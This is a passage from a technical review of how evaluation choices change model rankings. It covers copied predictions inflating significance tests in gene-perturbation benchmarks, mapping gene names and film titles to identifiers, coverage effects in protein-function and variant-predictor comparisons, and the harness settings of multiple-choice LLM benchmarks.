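A real experiment measures many cells for each silenced gene, but many models predict only one average profile. For these models, the evaluation code copies the predicted profile until it has one row for each real cell, then runs a Mann–Whitney test on each gene to check whether its predicted activity differs significantly from its activity in untreated control cells.

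This test pairs every predicted row with every control cell and counts the pairs in which the prediction is higher. If there were no difference, the expected count would be half the pairs. The standardised score Z is the actual count minus the expected count, divided by the standard deviation of the count. A Z above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose a model predicts a value above all 100 controls:

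- With one prediction, the count is 100, the expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is 29.2, so Z = 1.71.
- With 100 copies, the count is 10,000, the expected count is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 382.8, so Z = 13.06.

The prediction contains no new information, but Z is 7.62 times as large. A result that fell short of significance now has a p-value far below one in a trillion. For c copies and n controls, Panagopoulos and colleagues derive the factor

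√(c × (n + 2) / B), where B = c + n + 1 − (c³ − c) / ((c + n) × (c + n − 1))

The last term of B is the test's standard correction for tied values. It doesn't help, because it reduces the standard deviation. Without it, Z would be 12.2.

Across 620.9 million combinations of perturbation and gene, the test labelled 67.1% of the predicted changes significant. Of these, 8.7% were changes of less than about 7% in activity. The test also labelled 69.2% of predictions significant for a baseline that always predicts the average control cell, and so predicts no effect. This is probably because the average differs from a typical cell. If 80 of 100 control cells have a reading of zero for some gene, the average of all 100 is higher than those 80 readings, and copying that average many times makes the difference look like a strong effect.

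### Why Precision inherits the error

Overlap@N and Precision@N both compare the top of the model's list of significant genes with the top of the real list. Overlap@N sets the cutoff at N or the number of genes that really changed, whichever is smaller, so every model gets the same cutoff. Precision@N sets it at N or the number of genes on the model's own list, whichever is smaller, and the copied predictions make that list longer.

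Suppose 100 genes really changed and the cutoff, N, is 1,000. Model A lists 100 genes, of which 40 are right. Model B lists 5,000, with 60 right among its top 100 and 90 among its top 1,000. Overlap uses the top 100 for both models, so B scores higher, 0.60 to 0.40. Precision uses 100 genes for A and 1,000 for B, so A scores higher, 0.40 to 0.09. If N were 50, both metrics would use the top 50 genes for both models, so each model would get the same score on both metrics.

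In the experiment, the model's list had at least 1,000 genes about 95% of the time. These lists run from the largest predicted change to the smallest, so small cutoffs mostly include strong effects, and the doubtful genes matter only at larger cutoffs. The researchers therefore used only cutoffs of 50, 100 and 200 in their final comparison. This reduces the influence of the doubtful genes but doesn't correct the p-values, and they recommend an exact test on the uncopied prediction instead. They did not rerun the rankings with such a test, so it is unclear how many of the 26 changes of winner the copying caused.

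Other evaluations involve similar copying. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the winner of that public competition repeated its averaged predictions to meet one metric's requirements. In the 2026 competition, teams had to turn predicted averages into predictions for individual cells. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that changing only this step could move a score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

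### Picking one perturbation out of a pool

A model can have a low error on every gene and still predict nearly the same response to every perturbation. To detect this, some evaluators check whether a prediction matches its own perturbation better than others in a pool. Wu, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *PerturBench*, define this score for each perturbation:

rank score = (number of other perturbations whose predictions are at least as close to the measured result) / (number of other perturbations)

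A perfect score is 0, and random predictions average 0.5. The table shows four models that predicted drug effects in cell types for which their training data included no tests of those drugs. Higher is better for cosine similarity, which compares predicted and measured changes, and lower is better for the other two columns.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Error | Rank score (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
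| Simplified SAMS-VAE | 0.53 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simplified CPA | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.09 |
| Baseline that ignores the drug | 0.30 | 0.023 | 0.47 |
| Linear model | 0.16 | 0.030 | 0.28 |

The baseline uses only the cell type, yet it scores better than the linear model on cosine similarity and error. The rank score reverses their order, as well as the order of the two neural networks at the top.

The pool determines how hard this test is. A rank score of 0.05 means that about five other perturbations match better in a pool of 100, but about 58 in a pool of 1,157. If the metric is the share of correct answers in the top ten, guessing scores 10% with the smaller pool and 0.9% with the larger. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) points out that silencing different members of the same protein complex has similar effects, so a pool of related genes is harder than a random one. PerturBench's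 formula compares a model's predictions with each other, so the competing predictions also differ between models.

The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge used a pool of 100 test perturbations, according to BiopharmaTrend. Its perturbation discrimination score ranked the measured effects by their distance from each prediction, calculated as the sum of absolute differences across genes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues show in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* that the score depends heavily on the size of the predicted effects.

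A two-gene example shows why. Suppose silencing gene A changes the two genes by +3 and −3, silencing gene B changes them by +0.5 and +0.5, and a model predicts +1 and −1 for A. The prediction is 4 units from A's true effect and only 2 from B's, so the model fails. Multiplying the prediction by 100 changes the distances to 194 and 200, so the model passes, even though its average error per gene has risen from 2 to 97. When predictions are this large, which true effect is closer depends only on how well each one agrees with the predicted directions.

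The challenge also measured absolute error, which should have discouraged this, but it did not penalise models for doing worse than the baseline on that metric. Arc Institute reports that almost all of them did. The team that published the analysis of scaling came third with predictions scaled to suit the discrimination score. Organisers then added a second prize, based on the average rank across seven metrics among 50 leading entries. Altos Labs won it without placing in the top three on the original score, so the two scoring methods produced different winners.

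### Whether deep models beat simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues made the best-known case against deep learning for this task. When experimenters had activated two genes at once, a simple baseline that added the two separate effects together had substantially lower errors than all seven deep models tested. For single perturbations the models had not seen, no deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even a prediction equal to the average response in the training data. The best approach was a linear model that used perturbation data from another cell line.

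Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attribute deep models' poor results against simple baselines to the choice of metrics. They tested how well 13 metrics distinguished good predictions from uninformative ones on 14 datasets. Mean squared error and the correlation of changes relative to control cells often failed to distinguish them. Metrics based on ranks or weights consistently succeeded, and on these metrics deep models beat the average, the linear model and the prediction of no change.

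Many perturbations cause a similar stress response, so the average response correlates well with almost any of them. Slides from EMBL (2025), where Huber works, describe two alternatives. One is to use metrics that distinguish good controls from uninformative ones, as Miller and colleagues propose. The other is to measure changes from the average perturbed cell, which removes the shared response from the score. Both make it harder for the average to score well, which is appropriate if the purpose is to tell perturbations apart. But when metrics are selected partly because the average does badly on them, beating it is a modest achievement.

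The number of genes probably explains less of the dispute. Panagopoulos and colleagues also found that linear models were less competitive than Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had reported, and suggested that the earlier study's use of the 1,000 most active genes was partly responsible. However, that study had also tried the most changed genes, at several cutoffs, in its test of gene pairs and reached the same overall result. The newer results aren't very different either:

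| Method | Squared error | Correlation | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with known gene functions | 0.127 | 0.548 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Average training response | 0.124 | 0.489 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Linear model | 0.143 | 0.477 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| GEARS | 0.165 | 0.452 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| LPM | 0.251 | 0.267 | 0.042 | 0.044 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, does best overall. GEARS does worse than the linear model on error and correlation and only slightly better on the other two metrics. LPM, which beat every baseline in its own paper, comes last. Its low rank may be due to the test as much as the model, since the researchers used default settings and LPM had to predict perturbations absent from its training data.

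Which perturbations an evaluator includes can matter more. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) finds that simple baselines come close to solving about 40% of evaluations across nine datasets, leaving little room for any model to do better. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen report that a majority vote for each gene was 62% to 80% accurate on curated data, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

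### The latest results

Results from late 2026 still favour different methods in different tests. Sharma and Zelezniak compared their linear method, BiPert-ID, with a neural network called ExPert on the reverse task of identifying, from the cells, which of 1,157 genes an experimenter had silenced. The table gives the share of cases in which each model ranked the right gene in its top ten.

| What was new in the test | Number of tests | ExPert | BiPert-ID |
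|---|---|---|---|
| Cell line | 10 | 0.426 | 0.539 |
| Donor | 12 | 0.258 | 0.381 |
| Condition, with a familiar donor | 12 | 0.752 | 0.442 |
| All tests | 34 | 0.482 | 0.449 |

ExPert's overall lead comes entirely from tests on donors it had seen before. Without those tests, the linear method would rank first. GEARS and two other models designed to predict effects scored between 0.01 and 0.06 on four of the new cell lines, where guessing would score 0.009. Switching to a metric based on ranks therefore doesn't make every deep model perform well, although these three had to be adapted to a task they weren't built for.

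Deep models can now beat the average response, although most of the earlier ones in this comparison did not. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind language model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles. It learns how each response differs from the average instead of predicting the whole response. Across 32 test settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal in a correlation of gene changes, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage.

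The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge asked teams to predict responses in cell lines for which they had no perturbation data. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) says the organisers expanded the score to six metrics because a narrow score encourages teams to optimise for the metric instead of the biology. Illumina won with 0.440, well ahead of FlowState's 0.335, while the teams in second to seventh place scored within 0.020 of each other.

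According to DeepTech深科技, the leading teams adapted real measurements from other cells, mostly with statistical methods and smaller machine-learning components. The third-placed team used a large pretrained model but also combined its output with data from existing experiments. On the validation data, the leading models' predictions for different cell lines were more alike (similarity of 0.77 to 0.89) than the real experimental results (0.55). The models had learned the responses that cells share much better than the responses that differ between them.

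## Matching gene names and item titles to identifiers

An evaluator has to match the names in a prediction to the names in the answer key before scoring it. Gene names change over time, and several genes can share a name. A language model that recommends films may write a title that matches no catalogue entry, or matches two. The evaluator then has to either drop the unmatched item from the test or count it as wrong, and this choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

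There is less evidence on identifier mapping than on candidate sets. Only one study here isolates the effect of mapping gene names, and it found no ranking reversals, though it may have been unable to detect them. Rankings do reverse in protein function prediction and film recommendation, where models differ in how much of the test they cover.

### How gene names fail to match

Most genes have an official symbol, such as Ttr for the mouse gene that encodes the protein transthyretin, and many also have older symbols. Databases add codes that are meant to be more stable. The genome database Ensembl uses ENSMUSG00000061808 for Ttr.

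Gene symbols go out of date when committees rename genes. *Genenames.org*, a 2026 article by the committee that approves human gene symbols, reports that the placeholder symbol C20orf27 became ADISSP, short for "adipose secreted signaling protein". The committee aims to replace the placeholder symbols of another 427 protein-coding genes. If a prediction file uses the old symbol and the reference network uses the new one, a program that compares symbols as text will not match them.

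A symbol can also point to the wrong gene. Arg1 is the official mouse symbol for arginase 1, but it is also an old name for "androgen-regulated gene 1", whose official symbol is now Tinagl1. Ramp is an old name for two mouse genes, Zmym2 and Pamr1. Juszczak, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)*, estimate that such ambiguity could cause confusion for about 18% of human protein-coding genes and 10% of those in mice and rats. Researchers probably misidentify a much smaller share.

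Letter case matters because human gene symbols are mostly in capitals, while mouse symbols usually have only a capital first letter. When Juszczak and colleagues entered "Cklf" into the conversion tool bioDBnet, it returned the mouse genes Cklf and Cmtm2a. "CKLF" returned Klf5 and Klf15, and "ttr" returned nothing.

Spreadsheet programs can turn older gene symbols such as SEPT2 and MARCH1 into dates. Symbols in these families now begin with SEPTIN and MARCHF, which prevents the problem in new files but means evaluators have to convert another set of old names. In release 113 of Ensembl, a rat gene was listed with a stray space, as "Igsf7 l1", and the website's search treated this as two symbols and returned two other genes. Release 114 corrected the entry.

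The stable codes also change between database releases. *External Mappers*, a documentation page for the conversion tool IDTrack, describes how codes disappear, merge or split, so an old code may have no current equivalent or several. Mappings can also differ between databases at the same time. Ensembl linked the mouse genes Ccl27a and Ccl27b to the same code from NCBI, the main American gene database, while NCBI used that code only for Ccl27b.

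For comparisons between species, the evaluator also has to pair corresponding genes, such as each mouse gene with its human counterpart. Capitalising the mouse symbol works only if both genes have the same name. Matching by symbol also fails for genes that have no symbol, which make up 0.5% of protein-coding genes in mice and 28.2% in pigs in Ensembl.

### Four mapping rules

Suppose a prediction file contains five mouse gene names. An evaluator could use any of these rules:

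- **Exact:** accept only an official symbol with the same letter case.
- **Stepwise:** ignore case and look first among official symbols, then previous symbols, then other aliases. Stop at the first level with a match, and accept it only if it is a single gene.
- **Unique:** ignore case, search all levels together, and accept a name only if it has never belonged to a second gene.
- **Keep all:** accept every gene that has ever had the name.

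| Name in the file | Exact | Stepwise | Unique | Keep all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ttr | Ttr | Ttr | Ttr | Ttr |
| ttr | none | Ttr | Ttr | Ttr |
| Arg1 | Arg1 | Arg1 | none | Arg1, Tinagl1 |
| Cklf | Cklf | Cklf | none | Cklf, Cmtm2a, Klf5, Klf15 |
| Ramp | none | none | none | Zmym2, Pamr1 |
| Coverage | 60% | 80% | 40% | 100% |

Coverage is the share of names matched to an identifier, whether or not the match is right. If the file's author used Arg1 for the androgen-regulated gene, the exact and stepwise rules both assign the prediction to arginase and count it as a successful match. Keeping all candidates includes both the right gene and arginase.

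Published procedures differ in the same way. *Gene identifier mapping tutorial*, for researchers who submit gene data to a shared catalogue, uses the stepwise rule and excludes every ambiguous name. If two names map to the same gene, it averages their data. *An Endothelial Address for the Sphingosine 1-Phosphate Axis*, a cancer study, searches the levels in the same order but keeps all the candidates for an ambiguous name and flags them for review.

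If an evaluator accepts only gene symbols with a single Ensembl code, the number of symbols discarded also depends on the database file. The full file for Ensembl release 113 contains 1,501 human symbols with more than one code, mostly because it includes copies of genes on sequence fragments outside the standard chromosomes. Restricting the file to chromosomes leaves fewer than 30 such symbols.

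### How many names drop out

Mapping logs show that losses are usually small but vary between sources. In June 2026 the Bader Lab, which publishes collections of gene sets, converted eight mouse collections from NCBI gene codes to codes in the protein database UniProt. Between 1.2% and 9.9% of the genes had no equivalent. The log also counts annotations, each of which records that one gene belongs to one set. These are three of the eight collections:

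| Collection | Genes lost | Annotations lost |
|---|---|---|
| WikiPathways | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Pathbank | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| PFOCR | 9.9% | 2.3% |

PFOCR lost the largest share of its genes, but those genes belonged to few sets, so it kept nearly 98% of its annotations. Pathbank lost less than half as large a share of its genes but more than twice as large a share of its annotations. The share of genes lost is therefore a poor measure of how much of a test is lost.

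Losses can be close to zero when both sources use symbols and the evaluator updates them carefully. The cancer study updated all its sources to match the official table of August 2026 and matched 18,999 of 19,005 names, including the renamed SEPT and MARCH families. Neither log compares mapping rules or ranks models, so they show how much data can be lost in mapping but not whether model rankings change.

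### When unmatched items change the winner

Suppose models A and B each make 100 predictions. The evaluator can match 80 of A's, of which 60 are correct, and all 100 of B's, of which 65 are correct.

| Model | Matched | Correct | Score if unmatched items drop out | Score if unmatched items count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 60/80 = 0.75 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| B | 100 | 65 | 65/100 = 0.65 | 65/100 = 0.65 |

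A wins by 0.75 to 0.65 if the evaluator drops the unmatched items, and B wins by 0.65 to 0.60 if they count as wrong. The two scores differ by a factor equal to the coverage:

correct / all predictions = (matched / all predictions) × (correct / matched)

If both models had the same coverage, the second rule would lower both scores by the same proportion and not change their order. With unequal coverage, the model that is more accurate on its matched items stays ahead only if its higher accuracy outweighs any loss from lower coverage. A's accuracy on matched items is 0.75 and B's is 0.65, so A needs at least 0.65/0.75, or about 87%, of B's coverage to match B's score. A has only 80%, so it scores lower.

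The same formula shows why small losses rarely matter. If A had lost only 2% of its predictions and the evaluator had counted them as wrong, its score would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.735. A could then have fallen behind a fully matched rival only if its original lead was less than 0.015.

Switching mapping rules can also reorder models, but only if it changes their scores in different proportions. This can happen when one model's output uses older gene symbols than another's. It can also happen when all models use the same symbols, if one gets more of its correct answers from the genes the new rule adds. Even when models have equal coverage, an evaluator can reorder them by dropping one model's unmatched items and counting another's as wrong.

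Neither dropping unmatched items nor counting them as wrong shows how many of A's 20 unmatched predictions were right. A's true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80, and it beats B if at least six of the 20 are correct. The evaluator could find out by checking those 20 by hand. When the names can't be recovered, the best treatment depends on why they failed to match. Dropping them is reasonable if the evaluator's conversion table is out of date, because the model didn't cause the mismatch. If the model invented a gene or a film, counting the item as wrong makes more sense.

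### Kendiukhov's mapping test

Kendiukhov found many reversals when testing different candidate sets and reference networks. When the rules for standardising gene symbols were varied instead, none of the 165 comparisons between methods reversed. With no reversals in n comparisons, the upper end of the 95% interval Kendiukhov used is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which is 2.3% for n = 165. This assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is optimistic when they share methods and data.

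Coverage rose by 0.862 on average. Since coverage can't exceed 1, the average must have started at 0.138 or less and grown at least sevenfold. Kendiukhov concludes that, in this data, mapping let the evaluator score more predictions but didn't change which method was better.

But every method received the same changes. If they all take their gene names from the same table of measurements, an unmatched symbol removes the same gene from all of them. The test therefore provides little evidence about models whose outputs use different naming systems, where unequal losses are most likely.

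The scores may also have been too low to show a change. The average F1 fell by only 0.0000432. Kendiukhov writes a method's score as c × q, where c is its coverage and q is its quality on the matched part. If c grows sevenfold and the score stays the same, q must fall by about 86%. That could mean that nearly all the newly matched predictions were wrong, or that F1 was close to zero both before and after.

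Kendiukhov doesn't report the F1 scores, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. If the scores were around 0.3, a change of 0.0000432 would be trivial. But in Kendiukhov's related data, with 51 true links and 193,000 predictions, the highest possible F1 was about 0.0005, and the same change would be 8% of that.

Near-zero scores would also create ties, which can hide reversals. A pair of methods counts as reversed only if the product of its margins under the two mapping rules is negative. If neither method finds a true link under the strict rule, both score zero and their margin is zero, so the pair counts as stable whatever happens under the looser rule. Kendiukhov's result is good evidence that these methods did not change order, but it only weakly supports the broader claim that mapping rarely matters.

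Single-cell models could face unequal losses because each has a fixed vocabulary of genes and can't score a gene outside it. None of the studies here shows two such models swapping ranks for this reason. The nearest evidence is Kendiukhov's test of Geneformer on retinal cells. Attention outperformed correlation with both the longer and shorter gene lists, but its lead in AUC grew from 0.09 with 3,309 genes to 0.168 with 2,000, because correlation's AUC fell more. The shorter list also cut the number of silenced genes in the test from 1,251 to 418, so the two leads were measured on different sets of genes.

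### Protein functions and partial coverage

Coverage, the share of test proteins a method makes predictions for, has changed the order of methods that predict what proteins do. In CAFA, a recurring challenge, teams submit predictions for thousands of proteins, and the organisers wait for laboratory experiments to reveal some of the answers. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* (Jiang, Oron and colleagues, 2016) describes the second round, which let teams choose the proteins they made predictions for. The organisers scored each method both on every test protein, with a penalty for missing predictions (full mode), and on only the proteins it made predictions for (partial mode).

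Precision is the same in both modes at a given threshold, because it covers only proteins with predictions. Recall is an average over all the proteins in the mode, and a protein without predictions adds zero. Therefore

recall in full mode = coverage × recall in partial mode

A method with precision and recall of 0.624 in partial mode and coverage of 0.49 would have a recall of 0.306 in full mode. Its precision would stay the same, so its F1 would fall proportionally less than its recall, from 0.624 to 0.41.

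These numbers are close to those of a real method. DomFun predicts a protein's functions from its domains, the structural units that many proteins share. It looks up the domains in a separate database, which had no entry for 606 of the 3,089 test proteins in the third CAFA round. *Assigning protein function from domain-function associations using DomFun* compares it with the best entries in that round, using the highest F1 at any threshold. On molecular functions of proteins about which researchers already had some other information, DomFun's coverage was 0.49. It scored 0.624 in partial mode, where the best CAFA entry scored 0.623, and 0.431 in full mode, where the best entry scored 0.622. The best full-mode entry had full coverage, so it would also score 0.622 in partial mode. DomFun therefore ranks above that entry in partial mode and below it in full mode.

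DomFun's lead in partial mode is tiny, but other reversals in the same comparison are much larger. For predictions of where in the cell a protein works, the winning scores in partial mode were 0.908 and 0.825, from entries whose coverage rounds to zero. These entries cover less than 0.5% of proteins, so their F1 can't be above 0.01 in full mode, where the best entries scored 0.615.

Jiang and colleagues recommend full mode for comparing general-purpose methods. They describe partial mode as a measure of how well each method does on the proteins it chooses to make predictions for, which makes it a poor basis for a ranking. Researchers still use it to rank methods. In *Fast Genome-Wide Functional Annotation through Orthology Assignment by eggNOG-Mapper*, Huerta-Cepas, Forslund and colleagues (2017) compared their tool in partial mode with the 126 methods from the second round and ranked it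 first for biological processes. The tool made predictions for 25% to 34% of the proteins, so its recall in full mode could not have exceeded 0.34.

### Variant predictors with missing scores

Variant effect predictors estimate whether a small change to a protein is harmful, and many leave some changes unscored. Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays*, compared 97 predictors with laboratory measurements on 36 human proteins. About half the predictors covered only around 30% of the possible changes, mainly because their published files include only changes that a single-letter DNA mutation can cause. Mapping problems caused some of the other gaps.

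Missing scores made one predictor look misleadingly good on each of two proteins. PANTHER seemed far better than the other predictors on HMGCR, as did mutationTCN on PTEN, but each had scored far fewer protein changes than the others.

Livesey and Marsh therefore compared predictors two at a time, using only the changes that both scored, and ranked each predictor by how often it won. A predictor could still benefit from skipping a region where it would have done badly. To test this, they filled the remaining gaps with each predictor's most harmless score. One predictor's win rate fell by 6 percentage points and four others' rose by about as much, but the order at the top hardly changed.

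Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, also found a mostly stable order. Eight of the 26 predictors they highlighted had no score for at least 5% of the test variants, and one, EVE, had none for 37%. The researchers scored each predictor first on whichever of the 10,456 variants it covered, then on the 4,769 that all of them covered. AUC was higher on the common set for 23 of the 26, which suggests that the variants some predictors skip are harder. This gives predictors with gaps an advantage when the evaluator ignores missing scores, but here it was too small to change the ranking much.

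Other evaluators penalise missing predictions. *DNA binding analysis of rare variants in homeodomains reveals homeodomain specificity-determining residues* counts each one as a failure to detect harm or scores it as zero. The study obtained scores for 80 of its 92 variants and compared those scores with its laboratory results.

### Film titles written by a language model

Language models that recommend films by title have the same problem. Chiu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Projection for Mitigating Modality Bias in LLM-Based Sequential Recommendation*, gave models a user's history and 20 candidates, one of them correct. The language models wrote a title, and the evaluation code standardised it and accepted it only if it matched exactly one candidate. Conventional recommenders gave each candidate a score, so they always had full coverage. The paper defines two metrics:

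- valid ratio = matched titles / all test cases
- HR@1 = correct titles / matched titles

The denominator of HR@1 therefore excludes unmatched titles. Multiplying the two metrics gives the share of all test cases that a model got right.

The next table compares four ways of combining a language model with the conventional recommender GRU4Rec on MovieLens. Cosine-LM and Contrastive-LM are the paper's new methods. The paper reports ratios instead of counts, but the valid ratios are all consistent with a test of 95 cases, so the counts can be calculated on that assumption.

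| Model | Matched | Correct | Unmatched titles dropped | Unmatched titles wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive-LM | 84 | 41 | 0.488 | 0.432 |
| Cosine-LM | 94 | 44 | 0.468 | 0.463 |
| LLaRA | 92 | 42 | 0.457 | 0.442 |
| Direct | 94 | 38 | 0.404 | 0.400 |

Contrastive-LM drops from first place to third when its 11 unmatched titles count, because it named fewer correct films than Cosine-LM or LLaRA.

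The paper also seems to apply different rules to different models. Its reported HR@1 for LLaRA is 0.4421, which equals 42/95 but doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 92. LLaRA's unmatched titles therefore appear to count as wrong, while those of the new methods are excluded. Under these mixed rules, Contrastive-LM leads LLaRA by 0.046. Its lead falls to 0.031 if unmatched titles are excluded for both models, and LLaRA leads by 0.010 if they count as wrong for both.

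The same inconsistency can mislead a reader who tries to correct the scores. TALLRec, an older language-model recommender, has a printed HR@1 of 0.3895 on MovieLens, against 0.3750 for GRU4Rec alone. TALLRec's score equals 37/95, so it probably already counts unmatched titles as wrong. Multiplying it by TALLRec's valid ratio would then penalise those titles twice, lowering the score to 0.361 and wrongly ranking TALLRec below GRU4Rec.

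On music records from LastFM, the four models in the table keep their order under both rules. But first place overall switches between two versions of Contrastive-LM that use different conventional recommenders. The version with GRU4Rec leads 0.555 to 0.551 when unmatched titles are excluded and trails 0.541 to 0.546 when they count as wrong. All these reversals involve small differences. Cosine-LM beats Contrastive-LM by three correct films out of 95, which could easily be chance.

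For a working service, counting unmatched titles as wrong is the better default, because users can't watch a title that has no match. But this is fair only if the matching works well. In the first section, exact matching missed about half of the items that a human annotator had confirmed, and counting those as wrong would penalise the model for the evaluator's matching errors.

A larger candidate set can also reduce a language model's coverage, while a conventional recommender still covers every case. For example, a model may write "Cinderella" without a year. A set of 20 candidates will rarely contain two films with that title, but a full catalogue may contain both the 1950 and the 2015 versions. Because a title must match exactly one candidate, the answer is then invalid even if one of the two films is correct.

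## Answer options and answer reading in multiple-choice benchmarks

A multiple-choice question gives a language model a small candidate set, usually one correct answer and three wrong ones. The benchmark's creator chooses how many wrong options to list and where to get them. The evaluator decides what order to show the options in, how to label them, and how to tell which one the model picked. Any of these choices can change how models rank. The largest changes come from how the evaluator reads the answer, while most of the other choices reorder models whose scores were already close.

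### Reading the answer

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Melbourne and D. Perth. The evaluator can search the model's written reply for a letter or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, distinguish three ways of comparing these probabilities:

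- Symbol scoring shows all the options and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D.
- Hybrid scoring shows all the options and compares the probabilities of their full texts.
- Cloze scoring shows the question without the list and compares the probabilities of the option texts.

These methods can disagree about the same model. "Sydney" appears in far more text than "Canberra", which may raise its probability under cloze scoring even in a model that would choose B from the list. Length also affects the score, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If one option has a single part with probability 0.2 and another has three parts with probability 0.5 each, the first has the higher total (0.2 against 0.125) but the second has the higher average per part. Hybrid and cloze scoring normally adjust for length, so they would select the second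 option.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Replacing the answer letters with rare symbols, always putting the correct answer in the same position, or switching to cloze scoring changed models' rankings by up to eight places. Yi-6b fell from third to seventh or eighth with rare symbols or cloze scoring, while Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b moved by no more than two places.

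### Twenty-six settings and four winners

Parupudi's August 2026 study is the most detailed recent test. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA under 26 harness settings. Twenty-four of the settings combine four prompt formats with six option orders and take the answer from a letter or digit in the model's text. The other two use cloze scoring. The starting leaderboard comes from the reference setting, which uses plain letters and the original option order.

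Four models came first under at least one setting:

| Model | Rank in reference setting | Settings won | Median lead (questions) | Smallest lead (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 1 | 16 | 181.5 | 7 |
| qwen3-14b | 6 | 8 | 98.5 | 10 |
| llama3.3-70b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 11 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last two models won one cloze setting each, by 1 and 3 questions out of 3,679, which is too close to show which of them does better under cloze scoring. But chance does not explain why a model ranked 11th of 12 in the reference setting effectively ties for first under cloze scoring. The reference winner, gemma4-31b, dropped to ninth and tenth in those two settings.

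Across all settings, gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%, on questions where guessing would score 25%. Kendall's tau with the reference order averaged 0.42 and fell as low as −0.09. At the average tau, about 29% of model pairs were reversed. Parupudi also counted how many questions a model got right every time when only one part of the setup varied. On average, models did so for 60% of questions when the option order changed, 40% when the prompt format changed, and 31% when scoring switched between parsed text and cloze.

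Of the two main winners, gemma4-31b won under all six option orders when the labels were plain or bracketed letters, and qwen3-14b won under all six when they were digits. However, the digit format also lowered the winning score from about 88% to between 60% and 63%, and the models are unlikely to have known so much less when the options had numbers. The harness read at most eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for a digit from 1 to 4 standing alone. A model got no credit if it wrote the answer in words or began with an explanation.

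This is the coverage problem from the previous section. Parupudi counts unreadable answers as wrong without separating them from wrong choices, so qwen3-14b may have won the digit settings partly by following the format better. The letter parser can also find an answer where the model gave none. It converts the reply to capitals and looks for a standalone A, B, C or D, so it would read "This is a" as option A.

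Parupudi acknowledges that the two cloze settings produce much of the effect attributed to the reading method, including the lowest score of any model. If those settings are dropped because cloze scoring seems unsuitable for chat models, the 16–8 split between the main winners remains. The results also depend somewhat on TruthfulQA, where the correct answer always came first in the original order. Without that benchmark, mixtral-8x7b loses its only win. The study did not test frontier models, and none of the models could reason before answering, so the size of the effect may be different in current commercial systems.

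### Whether neighbouring models really tie

Parupudi also makes a stronger claim, that the order of models on the reference leaderboard comes almost entirely from questions where the answer changes with the harness. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 settings or wrong in all 26. The paper compares each pair of neighbours on the leaderboard using only the questions that are stable for both models. Five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on one question, and two differed on several questions, but the differences cancelled out. Parupudi concludes that the stable questions don't support the leaderboard's order.

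The definition makes ties likely even between models of very different ability. If a model guesses independently among four options, it is wrong in all 26 settings with probability (3/4)²⁶, or about 0.0006, so a question whose answer the model doesn't know will almost never count as stably wrong.

Suppose model A knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions, model B knows 600 of those 800, and both guess at the rest. They score about 85% and 70%. A's advantage comes from the 200 questions that only A knows. B guesses at these and gets nearly all of them right in some settings and wrong in others, so the comparison excludes them (199.9 of the 200 on average). This leaves the 600 questions that both models know, on which they tie.

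On average, 85% of a model's questions were unstable and 11% were right in every setting, which leaves about 4%, or 150 questions, wrong in every setting. Pure guessing on the entire test would produce only two such questions, so real models do make some stable errors. But a neighbouring model seldom gets those same questions right in every setting. Bias toward a position doesn't help to produce stable errors, because the six option orders put every option first at least once. A model that always picked the first option would therefore get every question right in some setting.

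The paper's own figures show that a tie on stable questions is a poor test of whether two models' ranking is reliable. Mixtral-8x7b leads llama3.2-3b by 8.2 percentage points in the reference setting and falls behind it in none of the 26 settings, yet the two tie on their 230 stable questions. Gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b also tie on their stable questions, but gemma4-12b leads by only 0.1 points and falls behind in 21 settings. Counting the settings in which the order reverses would distinguish these two cases. Parupudi does not claim that neighbouring models are equally good, and notes that each comparison uses only 72 to 336 questions.

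### Moving the options

Commercial models also change their answers when the order of the options changes. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, Qwen2.5-7B on 31% and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. On ARC, which has easier science questions, the rates ranged from 6% to 30%.

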